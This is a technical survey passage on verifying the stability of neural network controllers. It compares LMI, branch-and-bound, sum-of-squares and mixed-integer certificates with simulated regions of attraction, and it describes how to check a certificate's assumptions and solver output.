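All these methods replace the network with sector or slope bounds. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps QCs only for the unknown part of the plant. For everything else it uses α,β-CROWN, a program that computes linear bounds on a function over a box, like those of Reach-LP, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose.

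The certificate V is a quadratic function that a neural network can raise or lower by up to half. For every state with V ≤ c, every permitted disturbance and every permitted behaviour of the unknown part, the next state must also satisfy V ≤ c, and V must not rise by more than the dissipation inequality allows. If the unknown part can add at most 25% of the command u, the method represents that part's output as 0.25su, and the verifier treats s as another variable between −1 and 1.

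Training adjusts the controller and V together, in four repeated steps:

1. Draw random states and disturbances, and penalize violations of the two conditions.
2. Starting from random points, follow the gradient towards worse violations, and penalize those too. Random samples alone could miss thin regions where the conditions fail.
3. Penalize large values of V at chosen states around the initial region, so that the certified set grows to include them.
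4. When the search finds no violations for several rounds, simulate from a larger box and extend the training region to cover the trajectories that converge.

Only then does α,β-CROWN search for the largest c that it can prove. The plant was a pendulum whose motor could barely hold it horizontal, and the controller had two hidden states and eight ReLU neurons. One experiment certified an L2 gain of at most 100, the other stability with the 25% actuator error. Areas are in rad·rad/s, and times include verification:

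| Method | Area, gain bound | Time | Area, actuator error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| V trained, controller fixed | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The paper's headline figure is a region 78 times larger than the LMI's. Replacing the verifier makes the region 51 times larger before any training, and training adds another 52%. The LMI row also understates what LMIs can do, because it uses a V left over from the controller's design instead of choosing P to make the region large. For the trained V, the proven area of 12.5 is close to the limit, since the search for violations found none up to an area of 13.1.

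The proof has two gaps. First, the verifier can't confirm a strict inequality at the equilibrium, where both sides are zero, so the method excludes a small ball around it. The dissipation inequality is unproven inside that ball, and so is final convergence to the equilibrium. Second, the boxes meant to contain the set V ≤ c come from sampled points plus a small margin. If the samples miss part of the set, the proof misses it too. A box around the ellipsoid where the quadratic part of V is at most 2c is easy to compute and always contains the set, because the network can't lower V below half its quadratic part. This box is larger, so verification would probably take longer.

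### When to train first and certify afterwards

Joint training requires much larger SDPs than analysis. For the 64-neuron pendulum policy, the analysis SDP has 67 unknowns, while the imitation method's SDP would have 4,357 because it also contains the matrix L. Yin and colleagues state that the computation grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so each solution would take about 275,000 times as much computation. Projection methods require a similar amount, potentially after every update.

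For a network of that size, it makes sense to train in simulation without constraints, then run the analysis once. The 2026 experiments suggest that this loses little of the certified region. When the controller was fixed and only V was trained, the certified areas were 86% and 88% of those from joint training. However, that controller came from an LMI design, and a policy trained purely for reward may be much harder to certify.

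If the controller learns on the real plant, certifying it afterwards is too late. The engineer then chooses between a projection and a network with a built-in guarantee, depending mainly on how accurate the plant model is. Joint training is also the natural next step when a finished policy fails its analysis even with tighter constraints. It can start from the existing weights, so the engineer doesn't have to discard what the policy has learned.

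## How much smaller the certified region is than the simulated one

The pendulum certificates in the previous section covered areas from 0.16 to 12.5, which are hard to judge without knowing the size of the region of attraction. For a realistic loop, that size is usually estimated by simulation, so the ratio of certified to simulated volume depends on how the analyst samples and how long each simulation runs. Conservatism also doesn't explain the whole gap, because a certificate may cover plants that the analyst never simulates.

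### Comparing the two regions fairly

The certificate and the simulation have to use the same weights, actuator limits and time step. The analyst chooses a box that contains the certified region, draws starting states uniformly from it, and simulates each one. If a fraction p of them converges, then

volume ratio = (volume of the certified region) / (p × volume of the box)

If the certified region is an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, its volume is the volume of the unit ball divided by √det P. Estimating it from the samples used for the simulated region can fail badly. For example, in a system of ten independent copies of the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)), each copy converges from within 3.49 of zero. Of 10,000 states drawn from a box of half-width 5, about 277 converge, which gives the simulated volume to within about 6%. On average, fewer than one of the 10,000 lands in the largest ellipsoid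 that fits inside the region of attraction.

A simulation has to stop, and states near the boundary converge slowly, so some that would converge are not counted. Suppose the analyst runs 20 steps and counts a copy as converged if |x| is then below 0.1. The simulated region of one copy ends at about 3.34 instead of 3.49. For ten copies, this removes more than a third of the volume and makes the certificate look better than it is. A loose threshold has the opposite effect, because slow divergence can look like convergence.

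It is safer to stop each run when it enters a set whose fate is known. Any certified ellipsoid, however small, can serve as the arrival set, since every trajectory that enters it converges. Some plants also have a set from which no controller can recover. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, analyse a plant whose second state obeys

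x₂(k+1) = 1.05x₂(k) + 0.1 sat(u(k))

with the command limited to ±1. Once |x₂| reaches 2, the growth of 5% is at least as large as anything the actuator can subtract, so the state never returns. Runs that reach neither set by the last step are undecided. Counting them first as converged and then as diverged gives a range for p.

Even with a perfect stopping rule, the simulated region is neither an inner nor an outer bound on the region of attraction. For example, the biased loop from the section on ellipsoids, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 3(tanh(x(k) + 1.5) − tanh(1.5)), converges from every state between −1.73 and 1.32. It also converges from every state between −6.20 and −3.59, because a single step takes these states into the first interval. States between the two intervals overshoot to the right and diverge. Samples at −4 and 0 converge, so an analyst who fills in the space between them includes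 −2, which diverges. An analyst who samples only from −3 to 3 misses the second interval. An ellipsoid around the equilibrium can cover only part of the first interval, so the comparison should state whether it counts separate pieces.

More samples reduce the risk but don't remove it. If 10,000 random states from a region all converge, we can be 99% confident that less than 0.05% of its volume diverges, but we don't know where any diverging states are. Statistical guarantees for a whole loop can also take a long time to compute. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, mention that Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues needed roughly 500 hours to verify stability with a probability of 99% for a small problem.

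The volume ratio should be reported with the distance from the certified region to the nearest diverging sample. For an ellipsoid V ≤ 1, a convenient measure of this distance is the square root of the smallest V among the diverging samples, which is the factor by which the ellipsoid could grow before it reached a state known to diverge. A certified region can have a tiny volume ratio and still touch the true boundary in some directions, in which case it cannot grow without changing shape.

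### Where the gap comes from

Two copies of the scalar loop show how the effects of several causes multiply. Suppose each actuator delivers between 90% and 110% of its command, and the analyst restricts the neuron inputs to between -3 and 3.

| Region | Area | Share of the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States that converge with perfect actuators | 48.8 | |
| States that converge with every allowed actuator | 39.4 | 81% |
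| Largest ellipse inside that region | 30.9 | 79% |
| Certified ellipse, with neuron inputs within 3 of zero | 28.3 | 91% |

The certificate covers 58% of the region that a simulation with perfect actuators would show. The first loss comes from plant uncertainty and isn't a weakness of the certificate, because the excluded states diverge with some allowed actuators. Repeating every simulation with both actuators at 90% removes this loss from the comparison. This method works when the worst case is a known combination of a few parameters. For the vehicle, the simulated region stays too large because the steering actuator's error could come from any of infinitely many dynamic systems.

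The last row reflects the operating range. The analyst could choose a wider interval here, but sometimes the limit comes from the plant model. For example, the pendulum's bound on θ − sin θ held only within 0.73 radians of upright, while simulations of the full pendulum have no such limit. Computing a second simulated volume from only the trajectories that stay within the range shows how much of the gap is due to the limit.

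Loose activation bounds do not shrink the certified region in this example, because each sector inequality describes a single neuron that acts on its own copy of the plant. In the biased loop, they prevent the test from certifying any region until the analyst computes both sector limits from the interval. The test can then certify any half-width below 1.32, which covers up to 86% of the interval around the equilibrium. It misses the remaining 14% because a quadratic V centred on the equilibrium produces a symmetric interval, and the true interval extends further to the left.

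In a larger loop, the analyst can check whether the shape of V or loose bounds limit the certified region by searching for states where V fails to decrease in one step of the simulated loop. Suppose the certified set is V ≤ 1 and the smallest V at any such state is 1.05. No certificate based on this V can extend past 1.05, so sharper multipliers would enlarge the region very little and the analyst needs a different V. If the search finds no failure below V = 10, the same V leaves room for a larger region, and the bounds or the operating range are probably the limit.

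### The volume an ellipsoid loses

For n independent copies of x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)), a state converges to the origin exactly when each coordinate is within 3.49 of zero, so the region of attraction is a cube. The largest ellipsoid inside a cube is a ball, and the LMIs can certify a ball of almost that size because they split into n separate scalar tests. The plant is known exactly and the activation bounds add no conservatism, so the gap between the certified ball and the cube is due entirely to their different shapes.

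The sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates and the sum of their sixth powers are also valid Lyapunov functions, since every |xᵢ| shrinks inside the cube. Their level sets look like cubes with rounded corners. The table shows how much of the cube the largest set for each function fills.

| Copies | Ellipsoid | Fourth powers | Sixth powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| 4 | 31% | 68% | 82% |
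| 10 | 0.25% | 11% | 31% |

The function V = max |xᵢ| would recover the whole cube, and a ReLU network can compute this maximum exactly. So both polynomial and neural Lyapunov functions can help the certified region match the shape of the region of attraction. Most loops couple their states, and their regions of attraction are rarely cubes, so these percentages are not predictions for other plants.

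A volume ratio also looks worse in high dimensions than a ratio of lengths. The tenth root of 0.25% is 55%, so a cube with 55% of the original side length would have the same volume as the ball. Reporting this n-th root next to the ratio makes plants with different numbers of states easier to compare.

Plots, by contrast, can make a certificate appear to cover most of the region when it misses almost all of it. Papers on plants with many states usually show two-dimensional slices, with all other states held at equilibrium. For the ten copies, each such slice shows a disc that fills 79% of a square, although the ball fills only 0.25% of the cube.

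### Polynomial Lyapunov functions

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals vᵀQv, where v is a list of monomials such as 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. Such a polynomial is never negative, and we can search for Q by solving an SDP. The proof has the same structure as before, but V can now have degree four or six, the plant can be polynomial instead of linear, and the multipliers are sum-of-squares polynomials instead of numbers.

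Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) applied this idea to neural feedback loops by describing the network with polynomial equations and inequalities. The description is exact for ReLU. No polynomial equation describes tanh, so the analyst has to bound it with inequalities, such as a sector and the limits ±1. Detailleur and colleagues avoid this inexactness by building controllers from smooth functions that do satisfy polynomial equations. One such function is the positive solution y of y(y − v) = c for some c > 0. It behaves like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and setting c to zero gives the ReLU itself. They used functions of this type and a V of degree four to prove that a mass on a damped spring converges from every starting state under a bounded two-neuron controller. Their approach doesn't help with an existing tanh network, whose neurons still need inequalities.

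For loops that converge only locally, Detailleur and colleagues replace the usual search for V and then its largest level set with an algorithm that optimizes the certified set directly. It writes the set as

σ(x) ≤ α

where σ is a sum of squares that is zero at the equilibrium. One condition keeps trajectories inside this set and another makes V decrease on it, so the boundary no longer has to be a level set of V. The conditions contain products of unknowns, which the algorithm handles by alternating:

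1. Start from a small ellipsoid obtained from the linearized loop.
2. Hold σ fixed, and use a line search to find the largest α for which the SDP has a solution.
3. Hold the multipliers of the set fixed, and search for a new σ and a larger α, with the constraint that the new set contains the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until α stops growing.

Every SDP solved on the way is a valid certificate, so the analyst can stop at any time.

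The test case is a plant with two states that includes the equation for x₂ above. Its controller is a ReLU network with two layers of 5 neurons, trained on 62,500 samples from a model predictive controller, plus two neurons for the actuator limits. The algorithm stopped after seven iterations, when the solver could no longer find a solution within its numerical tolerance. Detailleur and colleagues give the final polynomial of degree four, with α = 2.84, but not the area of the certified set, which is about 3.0 by numerical integration. An ellipse with an area of about 2.7 fits inside, so the certified set is still close to an ellipse here, though a quadratic V might not have been able to certify that ellipse.

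The experiment compares the certified set with the predictive controller's feasible set, which contains the states from which that controller can find a plan that satisfies its constraints. The certified set has a smaller area but includes some states outside the feasible set. A feasible set is a poor substitute for a simulated region because it describes a different controller, and states outside it can still converge under the network.

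The main obstacle is the size of Q. Two states and 64 neurons give 66 variables, and a polynomial of degree four in 66 variables can need 2,278 monomials in v. Q then has about 2.6 million independent entries, compared with 67 unknowns in the ellipsoidal test. Leaving out most of the monomials, as Detailleur and colleagues do, keeps the SDP manageable but may exclude a polynomial that would have worked.

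### Exact search over the neurons

A mixed-integer program contains some variables that can only take whole-number values. Schwan and colleagues use one such variable per ReLU neuron to remove the activation loss completely. If a neuron's input v lies between m̲ < 0 and m̄ > 0, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ v − m̲(1 − β), y ≤ m̄β

with β equal to 0 or 1. Setting β = 1 forces y = v, and β = 0 forces y = 0. The solver explores the combinations of zeros and ones, and skips groups of combinations that it can rule out with a bound.

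The simpler of two methods for certifying a network that imitates a model predictive controller uses a predictive controller that still works if its command is off by a known amount. A solver computes the largest difference between this controller's command and the network's over all relevant states. In the example, a two-state power converter with a network of two layers of 50 neurons, the difference is at most 0.073, and the predictive controller tolerates 0.1. The network therefore brings the state from anywhere in the predictive controller's feasible set into a small region around the equilibrium. A linear controller takes over there, and the proof of final convergence depends on this switch. The certified region is a polytope, which can have many sides, so it doesn't lose volume as an ellipsoid does.

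The other approach uses the predictive controller's optimal cost as V and checks that it decreases at every step under the network's commands. The optimal cost is piecewise quadratic, so its level sets are not all ellipsoids. This check succeeded for a second converter network whose command differed from the original by up to 0.24, more than the first approach could have handled.

Finding the size of the certified region is harder. For an inner bound, Schwan and colleagues use the network's Lipschitz constant to construct a ball on which the check applies, then take the largest level set inside both this ball and the original controller's terminal region. The resulting set is again an ellipsoid, which they call "very conservative". Their outer bound is a polyhedron that contains all the states where this argument can apply. States outside it can still converge, so it does not bound the region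 of attraction.

The exact model also certifies networks that a test based on a few constants rejects. For a double integrator, a method by Fabiani and Goulart required the network to stay within 0.0010 of the predictive controller, and the Lipschitz constant of the error near the equilibrium to stay below 0.0436. None of the trained networks met these conditions, but directly checking that the optimal cost decreases succeeded for most of them, including some very small ones. Solve times grow exponentially with the number of neurons because each neuron adds a binary variable. They don't depend directly on the number of plant states, so the method suits small networks that control plants with many states.

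### Trained Lyapunov functions

A neural network can represent level sets that no low-degree polynomial can, but it has to be positive away from the equilibrium. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, guarantee this through the formula

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(xₑ)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − xₑ)‖₁

where φ is a neural network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number, and the last norm adds up absolute values. The formula makes V zero at xₑ and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights.

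Yang and colleagues certify the part of a level set V < ρ that lies inside a chosen box. From every state in the box with V < ρ, the next state must stay in the box and have a V smaller by a fixed fraction. Earlier methods required V to decrease on the whole box and then took the largest level set that fits inside it. They illustrate the difference with a loop that multiplies each of two states by 0.9 at every step. With V = x₁² + x₂² and the box [−1, 1]², the earlier methods certify the unit disc, while the new condition certifies the whole square. The disc fills 79% of the square, and with ten states the ball would fill only 0.25% of the box, as in the cube example. The loop converges from every state, so only the choice of box limits the region certified by the new condition.

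As in the joint training method of the previous section, a gradient search for violations guides the training, and α,β-CROWN verifies the result afterwards. It uses branch and bound, which splits the box wherever the bounds are inconclusive. Bisection finds the largest ρ that passes verification.

For a planar quadrotor with six states, certification was impossible when V had to decrease on the whole box, because the gradient search always found violations. With the less restrictive condition, training removed the violations the search could find, and verification took 1.1 hours. Verification took 8.9 hours for a harder version, in which the quadrotor senses its surroundings with six lidar rays and a second network estimates the state. A certificate for such a loop covers the error of the state estimate as well as the state, so a simulation must sample both for a fair comparison.

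Yang and colleagues also applied their verifier to networks trained using Wu and colleagues' (2023) method. It certified larger regions than the original verifier on the same pendulum and vehicle path-tracking networks. It took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a four-state cart-pole, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a six-state planar aircraft. The original code had skipped part of the aircraft's box, and a corrected version failed to verify the model.

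Yang and colleagues' own trained pendulum and vehicle controllers have certified regions that contain those of all the earlier methods in the comparison. But here the controllers differ too, and a better controller has a larger region of attraction. Torque limits also affect the region's size. Earlier pendulum studies allowed a torque of 8.15 times the largest gravitational torque, while Yang and colleagues' version with only an angle sensor allows one third of the largest gravitational torque. Without a simulated region for each controller, we can't tell how much of an increase comes from a tighter certificate.

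### The reported regions

Table rows with the same letter describe the same loop, and only those rows can be compared with each other. The rows marked A come from *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, which extends the approach of Yang and colleagues to disturbances and uncertain plants. A dash in the last column means the time is missing.

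| Group | Plant | Network | Certificate | Certified region | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Pendulum with disturbance | 8 ReLU neurons with memory | Quadratic V, LMI | Area 0.16 | 0.03 min |
| A | Same | Same | Same V, branch and bound | Area 8.2 | 9 min |
| A | Same | Same | Trained V, branch and bound | Area 10.8 | 36 min |
| B | Pendulum, 2 states | From Wu and colleagues | Level set inside the box | Plot only | 7.8 s |
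| B | Same | Same | Level set cut off by the box | Plot only, larger | 11.3 s |
| C | Path tracking, 2 states | From Wu and colleagues | Level set inside the box | Plot only | 13.3 s |
| C | Same | Same | Level set cut off by the box | Plot only, larger | 11.7 s |
| none | Quadrotor, 6 states | From Yang and colleagues | Trained V, branch and bound | Plots of slices | 1.1 h |
| none | Saturated plant, 2 states | 2 layers of 5 ReLU neurons | Sum of squares, degree 4 | Area about 3.0 | – |
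| none | Power converter, 2 states | 2 layers of 50 ReLU neurons | Mixed-integer | Feasible set of the original controller | – |

Only group A has numbers for several certificates of the same loop. There, changing the verifier while keeping the quadratic V greatly enlarged the certified region, which suggests that loose bounds, not the ellipsoid's shape, caused most of the gap. Training a new V added only another 32%. A quadratic V chosen to make the region large would probably have narrowed both differences.

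None of the rows compares the certified volume with a simulated one. In the quadrotor experiments, Yang and colleagues simulated trajectories from inside the certified region and confirmed that V decreased along them. This tests the certificate but doesn't show how many converging states lie outside the region. Their code is public, so other researchers could sample those states and estimate the ratio of the two volumes.

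## Checking a certificate before relying on it

Someone who receives a certificate can check it without repeating the search that produced it. They need the plant matrices, the sampling period, the network's weights as installed, the equilibrium, every neuron's interval and sector limits, P, and the multipliers. For an uncertain plant, they also need the IQC's filter and matrix M. Even a correctly computed P proves nothing about a loop that differs from the one analysed, so the first six checks compare the certificate's assumptions with the real loop, and the last checks the arithmetic.

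Most of the examples use the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7 tanh(x(k)) and the certificate P = λ = 1/9, which correctly certifies the interval from −3 to 3.

### The equilibrium

The equilibrium check computes Axₑ + Bπ(xₑ) with the installed weights and compares the result with xₑ. It fails if the two differ by more than rounding error. A residual near 10⁻¹⁵ is normal for a computed equilibrium, but a strict proof must still show that a true equilibrium lies nearby.

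Biases are a common cause of failure. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) sets the controller's biases to zero before stating its stability theorems. If later retraining adds a bias of 0.1 to the command in the scalar loop, the state settles at 0.20 instead of 0. The certified interval is also wrong, because a state that starts at 3 now moves to 3.003 and diverges.

### The activation intervals

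For each first-layer neuron, the reader computes √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), the largest deviation of the neuron's input anywhere in the ellipsoid. The check fails if this deviation exceeds the half-width that the analyst used for the sector limits. The reader then recomputes the deeper intervals and all the sector limits from the weights.

A false certificate shows what this check catches. The scalar certificate computed earlier, P = 0.25 and λ = 0.2, is correct for the interval from −2 to 2, where the lower sector limit is 0.482. Suppose the analyst divides both numbers by 4, so that the ellipsoid becomes the interval from −4 to 4, but keeps the old sector. The decrease LMI has the matrix with rows

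[−0.0207, 0.0216]

[0.0216, −0.0694]

which is still negative definite. The containment LMI requires 1/P ≤ 4, but 1/P is 16.

From x = 3.6, which is inside the claimed interval, the loop moves to 3.62 and V rises from 0.810 to 0.819. The state leaves the interval at the ninth step and diverges. The decrease LMI guarantees that V falls only where the sector term is nonnegative. Here the term is −0.1917 because tanh(3.6)/3.6 is 0.277, well below the assumed lower limit of 0.482.

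If the certificate couples neurons, the reader should also check that those neurons share an activation function and receive the same input at equilibrium. The invalid version of LipSDP violated a similar restriction.

### The operating ranges

Bounds on the plant's nonlinear parts often hold only in a stated range, such as angles within 0.73 radians for the pendulum. The largest angle in the ellipsoid is √(P⁻¹)₁₁, and the check fails if this exceeds 0.73.

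With an IQC filter, the calculation has to use the whole matrix P, not just the block P_x that describes the certified region. Suppose the plant and the filter have one state each, and P has rows [1, 0.8] and [0.8, 1]. The certified region is |x| ≤ 1 because the filter starts at zero, but once the filter state moves, the proof allows |x| to reach 1.67. A bound that holds only for |x| ≤ 1.2 is therefore too narrow for the proof, although it would look sufficient on a plot of the certified region.

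The limits should be rounded outwards. Yin and colleagues print an upper slope limit of 0.2548 for θ − sin θ, but the exact value is 1 − cos 0.73 ≈ 0.25483. The printed limit fails in the outermost 0.00004 radians of the range. The error has almost no practical effect, but an exact proof would need the larger number.

### The unknown part of the plant

An IQC can be tested against recordings of the real component. The test runs the recorded p and q through the filter, starting from ψ = 0, and adds up r(k)ᵀMr(k). If the running total is negative at any step by more than measurement error could explain, the IQC does not describe the component. Otherwise, the IQC is consistent with that recording but remains an assumption.

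For an actuator error with gain at most 0.1, the total is the sum of 0.01p² − q², where p is the command and q is the error. If the command is 1 for three steps and the recorded errors are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08, the running totals are 0.0075, 0.0031 and 0.0067. None is negative, so the record is consistent with the IQC. However, the record violates the assumption of a certificate that requires an error of at most 10% at every instant, because the second error is 12%.

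If the controller takes over at the second step of this record, when the actuator is already moving, the first total is −0.0044 and the IQC fails. The tests should therefore include every condition in which the controller might be switched on.

### The discrete-time model

A digital controller holds each command until the next sample, so A and B must describe the plant's motion over a whole sampling period with the command held constant. For a linear plant, a matrix exponential gives A and B exactly. The check fails if the computed matrices differ from the certificate's by more than the uncertainty it covers.

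Take a unit mass with position p and velocity v, pushed with the force u = −p − 2.2v, which the controller updates once per second. Euler's method, which assumes constant velocity during each step, gives the model

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)

The eigenvalues of this loop are 0.36 and −0.56, so the Lyapunov test certifies it as stable. But the model omits the force's effect on position during the step, which adds u(k)/2 to the next position. With that term, the eigenvalues are 0.56 and −1.26, so the real loop is unstable.

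A continuous-time certificate would miss this too, since the loop is stable if the force is updated continuously. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* has separate theorems for the two cases, and a certificate for one does not apply to the other. For a nonlinear plant, one can test the model by integrating the motion accurately over one period from many states in the region and checking that the difference from the model stays within the bounds on the unknown part.

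### Saturation and state estimates

This check compares the largest command the network can issue in the certified region with the actuator's limit. A certificate fails the check if the command can exceed the limit and the analysis has no saturation block. In the scalar loop, the command reaches almost 0.7. With an actuator limit of 0.5, every state beyond 2.5 diverges, although the certificate covers states up to 3.

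The network may also receive an estimate of the state instead of the state itself. The certificate then needs to include the estimation error, as those of Yang and colleagues do. A certificate that includes only the plant's states holds only when the estimate is perfect. Suppose the scalar loop starts at 3 while the estimator still outputs zero. The first command is zero, so the state moves to 3.6, and from there the controller can't bring it back even with perfect measurements.

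### Documented errors in solver output

Semidefinite solvers stop when the constraints hold approximately. *A Hierarchy of Spectral Gap Certificates for Frustration-Free Spin Systems* (2024) puts the precision at about 10⁻⁸ for MOSEK, which Yin and colleagues also used. No numerical solver can guarantee the quality of its output in advance, according to *Optimization on linear matrix inequalities for polynomial systems control* (2013).

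The documented failures come from program verification and polynomial optimization, not from neural network controllers. But a program loop updates its variables much as a closed loop updates its state, and the proofs look for a similar kind of invariant set. Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, presents a loop that repeats two assignments,

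x₁ = x₁x₂, then x₂ = −x₁

from any point within 1.5 of the origin. The optimization returned this polynomial, which should stay non-negative forever:

1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

It does not, because three passes through the loop from (1.06, 1.06) bring it to about −2.4, and the variables then grow without bound. Roux says that such errors can occur "without warning". He also shows that a degree-six invariant that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015 is wrong.

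Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017) included three invariant problems known to be false among their benchmarks. Their validation method correctly did not prove any of them. It also failed to prove three statements known to be true, so a failed validation does not show that a certificate is false.

*In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization* (Lasserre and Magron, 2018) explains that some wrong results in polynomial optimization occur because the solver in effect optimizes a slightly different polynomial from the one it was given. In *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) added a symbolic check to their method because numerical error could make its safety certificates unsound.

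### Verifying the returned matrices

Replacing "< 0" with "≤ −10⁻⁶I" leaves room for errors of around 10⁻⁸. This margin doesn't prove that the original inequality holds, because errors can be larger in a badly scaled problem.

The ellipsoidal test makes verification easy, because any positive definite P and non-negative λ that satisfy the LMIs are valid, however the solver found them. The recipient can treat the returned decimals as exact and substitute them. For the correct certificate with P = 0.25 and λ = 0.2, first round the lower sector limit down from 0.482 to 0.48, which only loosens the sector. The decrease matrix then has exactly the rows

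[−0.082, 0.086]

[0.086, −0.2775]

Its top left entry is negative and its determinant is exactly 0.015359, so it is negative definite, and no rounding has entered the proof.

Determinants also work for larger matrices. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) checks semidefiniteness exactly through the principal minors, the determinants of all submatrices that use the same rows and columns. A 66 × 66 matrix has 2⁶⁶ − 1 of these. A strict inequality requires positive definiteness instead, which can be checked with only the 66 minors that start in the top left corner. The fractions in the calculation can still become very long.

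Martin-Dorel and Roux use ordinary floating-point numbers instead. A Cholesky factorization writes a matrix as RᵀR, which proves that the matrix is positive semidefinite. The factorization fails if it requires the square root of a negative number, but rounding errors could let it succeed on a slightly indefinite matrix. Martin-Dorel and Roux therefore first subtract a small number c from every diagonal entry. Rump proved that if the factorization still succeeds, the original matrix is positive definite. For a 66 × 66 matrix with diagonal entries near 1, c is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

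This applies to the decrease LMI after changing the sign of its matrix. Computing the entries also introduces rounding error, which interval arithmetic can bound. If no entry is off by more than δ, subtracting a further sδ from the diagonal covers the error, where s is the number of rows. Alternatively, *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) uses interval arithmetic to compute a rigorous lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. Standard eigenvalue routines don't provide such a bound, so a computed value close to zero doesn't establish the sign of the true eigenvalue.

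Sum-of-squares certificates need a larger margin. Their matrix Q must reproduce a given polynomial exactly, but the solver matches the coefficients only to about 10⁻⁸. Martin-Dorel and Roux recompute the mismatch δ, because the solver's figure has rounding error, and then require Q − sδI to be positive semidefinite, where s is the number of rows in Q. For the polynomial with 2,278 monomials in the previous section, sδ would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so a margin of 10⁻⁶ would be too small. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) instead converts the result into an exact sum of squares with rational coefficients.

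If a containment LMI fails by 10⁻⁸, multiplying P and λ by 1.000001 will usually fix it. This shrinks the ellipsoid by less than a millionth and leaves the decrease LMI satisfied. If the decrease LMI fails, the analyst has to solve again with a larger margin.

The checking program can contain errors too. A physics paper, *Improving the lower bound on the Laughlin gap* (2026), verifies each of its certificates with at least two independently written exact programs. It also reports that the check rejected deliberately damaged certificates, whether the damage was a change of one part in a million to all the integers or the removal of any row. The false certificate for the interval from −4 to 4 can be used as a similar test, because a program that accepts it is not checking containment.

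These checks matter even more when a neural network generates the certificate. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026) write in *LMI-Net* that learned methods often fail to preserve the linear matrix inequalities that a guarantee requires. They add a layer that projects the network's output towards matrices that satisfy these inequalities. The projection is iterative and stops after finitely many steps, so its output needs the same checks.

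### Refuting a certificate by simulation

One simulated trajectory that starts inside the certified region and diverges is enough to refute the certificate or its implementation. The simulation should include everything known about the real loop, especially the features the analysis simplified. For an uncertain plant, it should also cover extreme cases of the permitted behaviour.

The best starting states are usually on the boundary. In the false interval from −4 to 4, about 13% of the states diverge, so 20 random starts would have a 7% chance of missing them all. Starting at either end finds the error immediately. For an ellipsoid, a random starting state on the boundary is xₑ + P^(−1/2)s, where s is a random vector of length 1.

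For an exactly known plant, a single rise in V is enough to disprove the certificate, so the simulation doesn't have to run until the state diverges. With an IQC, the test is whether V, evaluated on the plant and filter states together, ever exceeds its starting value. The plant state can leave the certified region and return without failing this test.

The trajectory that violates the bound on V also helps to locate the error. At each step, one can check whether the next state agrees with the model, whether every neuron's input is in its interval, whether the plant's signals are in their ranges, and whether the running IQC total is non-negative. If every check passes up to the step where the violation occurs, the error is in the sector limits, the LMI or the solver's output. In the false certificate, the second check fails at the first step, because the neuron's input is 3.6 and its interval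 ends at 2.

SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together, can also search for a state that violates a certificate's conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold everywhere in the region. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) used this approach for models with up to ten dimensions, and *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) also uses it. One of the solvers in the 2023 framework, dReal, can return a state that violates only a slightly perturbed version of the conditions, so the analyst should evaluate the original conditions at that state before rejecting the certificate.
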